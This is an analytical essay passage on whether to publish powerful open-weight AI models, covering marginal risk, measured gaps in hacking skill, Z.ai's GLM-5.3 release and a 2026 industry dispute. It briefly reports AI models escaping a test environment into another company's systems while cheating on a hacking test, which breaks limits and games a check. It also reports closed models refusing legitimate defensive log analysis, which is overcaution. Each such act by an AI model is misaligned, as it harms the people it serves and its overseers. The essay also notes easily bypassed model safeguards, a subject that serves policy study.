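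Publishing is worse than secrecy if its monthly harm exceeds its monthly benefit. If the harm were 5 units instead of 10, publishing would score +6. The rival's timing affects only the size of the score. With the harm at 10, publishing would score −4 if the rival were a month away and −96 if it were two years away.

Publishing would score higher than hosting if its harm fell below 4 units a month and the figures for hosting stayed the same. Better defences would probably reduce the harm from both. If they cut each harm to a quarter of its current level, publishing (36 − 15) and hosting (24 − 3) would tie at 21, and any further improvement in defences would favour publishing.

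Hosting could also turn out worse than secrecy if attackers got past the host's controls often enough to do more than 4 units of harm a month, or if distillation let the rival publish sooner. For example, if the rival trains on the hosted model's answers and publishes after four months instead of six, hosting produces a gain of 8 units in the first four months and the rival's open model causes a loss of 8 in the next two. Hosting is then no better than secrecy.

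The developer's decision depends on how much of the harm it pays for. If it earns 12 and the harm totals 60, it breaks even when it pays for a fifth of the harm. A law might assign it a quarter, but victims who never discover which model an attacker used will not sue, so the share it actually pays could easily be lower.

Liability is a poor remedy for rare disasters, even if the law assigns responsibility perfectly, because a developer may be unable to pay for its share of the harm. An average of ten units of harm a month could mean a steady amount of fraud, or a 1 percent chance each month of a disaster costing 1,000 units. A developer responsible for a quarter of that disaster would owe 250 units, but if it were worth only 50, it could not pay the rest. Its expected payments would be about half a unit a month, or 3 over six months, so it would still expect to make 9 units by publishing.

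### Marginal risk and the advice of 2024

The harm in the example is marginal harm, which real developers have to estimate. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly asked who would have obtained dangerous knowledge anyway.

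Suppose criminals break into 40 hospitals per month before a model's release and 46 per month afterwards, and use the model in 20 of those 46 attacks. If nothing else has changed, the release causes 6 extra attacks per month, because the criminals would have carried out the other 14 with different tools. A newspaper would overstate the marginal harm if it attributed all 20 to the model, and a developer would overlook that harm by answering that hospitals were already under attack.

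Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk. They thought this explained why the debate was so heated, since researchers were answering different parts of the question with different assumptions. Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta or Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models, but the paper's criticism of the evidence was reasonable.

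Some of the examples Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024 are now out of date. They judged the marginal risk from automated detection of software flaws to be low, because people already had experience with it from earlier tools. Models now build complete attacks as well as finding flaws. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved, so their method still applies even where a particular judgement is outdated.

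A closed model with the same skill reduces the marginal risk of an open one only if attackers can use it. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. An attacker who cannot get past those safeguards cannot use Claude in place of an open model, even if Claude has the necessary skill.

The US government took a similar approach to marginal risk in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds, and measure how long open models took to match the leading closed ones. If the risks grew, the government could then restrict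 access or take other measures.

NTIA based this advice on the evidence available at the time, 21 months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, though people sometimes cite it as approval of open weights. NTIA also saw a risk in its own plan that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. A government could still restrict a hosted model at that point, but if the weights were already public, it would be too late for that model.

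### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the kind of measurement the NTIA recommended. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure came from 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with some technical background to those for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier.

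The higher figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and tended to stall after step 11. AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks, and because a model might stall either for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks had no defenders, so the results are also weak evidence of how the model would do against well-guarded companies.

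CAISI's hacking tests also put GLM-5.2 about four months behind. In overall ability, CAISI found the model about six months behind, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how quickly open models would catch up with the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Barry estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which arrived in August, but Barry and AISI used different sets of tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened.

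AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Four months is enough to fix most software if people start at once, but not much time for a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff.

The gap is less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish, who needs to know how soon someone else will publish a similar model. If Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had such a model about five months before GLM-5.3 became available to download. Z.ai's decision about GLM-5.3 in August was different because the model was behind the closed frontier but ahead of other open models, so the relevant comparison was with the next open release. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. If that model is about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, withholding GLM-5.3 would have delayed attackers' access to such a model by only about two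 months.

Z.ai could not have known this in August, and any developer can be wrong about its rivals. Also, if each developer publishes because it expects the others to do so within two months, dangerous models will spread quickly even though no single release appears to add much.

### The GLM-5.3 delay and release

In August 2026, Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own service and announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks. The company had made the model by training GLM-5.2 further on many kinds of simulated programming jobs, without changing its architecture. It had trained the model to find security flaws but, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them.

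In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, the attack-building test that CAISI also used. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent and Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent. Claude Mythos 5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 78.0 percent. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, GLM-5.3 came first with 84.5 percent, slightly ahead of Mythos 5.

During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings and worked on its safeguards. Axios reports that the company also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. Z.ai admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights after release. Meanwhile, it published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash.

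This resembled OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, but it was much shorter and Z.ai said in advance when it would end. In the invented example, holding the weights back for two weeks would raise the score for publishing only from −24 to −22, unless people used the time to reduce the later harm. The partners may have reduced it by finding flaws. The work on safeguards seems to have achieved less, given how easily Anthropic got past the safeguards after the release.

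Z.ai then published the weights. Fasano and colleagues report that on September 17, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of hacking. In Anthropic's own analysis, published on September 29, they concluded that the weak safeguards had significantly increased what malicious people could do. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

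A week after Anthropic's report, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that the weights had been public for more than a month and that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to them. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

Lambert's point is some evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about ordinary crime. Suppose criminals carried out two serious attacks with GLM-5.3 in the first month, and investigators had a 10 percent chance of publicly identifying the model in each case. The chance that the public would not learn of the model's role in either attack would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If investigators identified the model half the time, it would be 25 percent. Investigators can seldom tell from a damaged server which model wrote the attack, and Z.ai cannot check logs on other people's computers.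 Attackers may also need more than a month to build new tools into their operations.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives another reason for calm. When American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks in July, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. However, the article appeared before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, and in Z.ai's tests GLM-5.3 was far better than K3 at this kind of work. The K3 result is therefore weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which was released a month later.

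### The industry dispute of 2026

By the time of Anthropic's report, AI companies had been arguing publicly for two months. On July 24, NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM, Meta and 21 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI. Google also signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not.

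The letter came as American officials were threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies, which they accused of copying American models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Some supporters of open weights feared that the government would restrict open models in general.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights as a category. It wanted to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

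The signatories treated weights as a capability when they argued that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models that are about as good. Hugging Face had recently needed such a model, after some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into its systems in July while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because the material looked like an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

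The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that an outside company can't stop them from using, but weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights. A developer could have checked who Hugging Face was and given it a hosted model with fewer restrictions. But somebody has to do that check before an emergency, and Hugging Face also wanted to keep sensitive records on its own computers. Uren, who opposes an outright ban on foreign open models, also sees a risk in them. OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards for the test, so the attack showed what criminals might do with an equally capable open model after removing its safeguards.

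Amodei also thinks of weights as a capability but doubts that defenders will always benefit more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Amodei presented this as a worry to test before release. It is a fair objection to applying conclusions from software, where people can distribute a fix in days, to fields where fixes take longer.

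The letter also argues that outside researchers can examine open models, find their faults and improve them. This assumes that the weights are information, or at least evidence from which people can learn, which is true for many kinds of research. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models often retire them, which prevents other scientists from repeating earlier experiments. But they point out that answering some questions, such as how a model acquired a bias, also requires the training data. A developer could also give the weights only to vetted researchers, though outsiders would then depend on the developer's choice of researchers.

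The argument from freedom is mostly about weights as a product. The letter's signatories want customers to control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. AISI similarly lists a dependable model that a provider can't change or withdraw among the benefits of open weights. Nobody can undo a release, which makes it dangerous but is also one of its main attractions. Banks and criminals who rely on a model both want it to remain available.

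Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, calls preventing concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues object in particular to a few companies deciding what behaviour is acceptable in models that much of society uses. This argument assumes that weights are a capability, because controlling them would give nobody much power if the models could do little. It therefore becomes stronger as models improve, but so does the argument from misuse, so neither can settle the matter alone. Open weights also protect people against a government that controls access, but they mainly protect those who can afford to run them.

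On distillation, the two sides disagree about what a model's answers are. The letter defends it as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology, which suggests the answers are information. American officials call large-scale distillation theft, which treats the model's abilities as property. But the letter accepts that the law should deal with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. Uren quotes Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

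Axios notes that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights, but OpenAI and Google signed even though they mostly sell closed models. Three weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models that hack nearly as well as the best models would probably make the threat grow much faster. Supporting open weights in general is consistent with opposing the release of a particular model.

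The letter opposes a prohibition that Anthropic says it does not want, so the two positions are closer than the public quarrel suggests. They differ more over when the government should act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a hosted model, which the host can change or withdraw, but harder to defend for the most capable open weights. A testing requirement, however, needs a rule for models that fail. If failure could block publication, many signatories would probably see the requirement as the restriction they feared.

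### Assessing each part separately

Assessing each component of a release, and each relevant property, separately could avoid the argument over what weights are. Kapoor and colleagues suggest part of such a method. For each thing a developer could share, such as the weights, code or training data, they distinguish who may have it, what they may do with it, and how this may change over time. NTIA likewise treats openness as a spectrum, noting that a developer could give weights only to vetted researchers, or publish a basic model while keeping a specialised version closed.

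In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, divide the risk into parts. They ask where and under what oversight people will run a model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the result. They argue that open models need a larger margin of safety than hosted ones because developers lose most of their controls once they release the weights.

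Z.ai could have applied this approach to GLM-5.3 roughly as follows:

| Component | Property that matters most | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | They tell attackers and defenders what the model can do | Publish, with some warning to defenders first |
| Recipe for the security training | It helps other developers produce the same skill | Share with selected researchers |
| Full weights | Attackers can run and alter them, and nobody can recall them | Host until tests and repairs are further along |
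| Weights trained without the security exercises | They may be less useful for attacks but still good for programming | Test, then perhaps publish |
| Filters and monitoring software | They help honest companies run the model safely | Publish |

Assessing each part of a release separately is more informative than calling the whole release dangerous or safe, and it makes compromises easier to see. Moonshot chose something like the fourth row with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing security material from the training data before it published the weights in November. A developer could also match each remedy to the part it suits by delaying the scores briefly, hosting the full weights, and providing warnings and repairs for whatever it publishes.

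Courts and licensing officers would still need categories, because the law attaches duties to products, exports and speech. They could apply different rules to different components, as export law already does with software and technology. This would be complicated, but lawyers are used to working with such distinctions.

Assessment is difficult mainly because the components and properties affect one another. A filter that is useful while the developer hosts the weights is almost useless against an attacker who has downloaded them. Weights trained without security exercises may seem fairly safe until someone publishes the recipe for those exercises, and the recipe may seem harmless while nobody outside the company has a suitable model to train. Even the five components in the table, each either published or withheld, allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and testing each against three kinds of attacker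 would take 96 assessments. Other people can also supply a missing part later, as they did when Microsoft released DialoGPT without the code that produced its replies. A developer that approves each component separately might therefore publish a combination it would have rejected as a whole.
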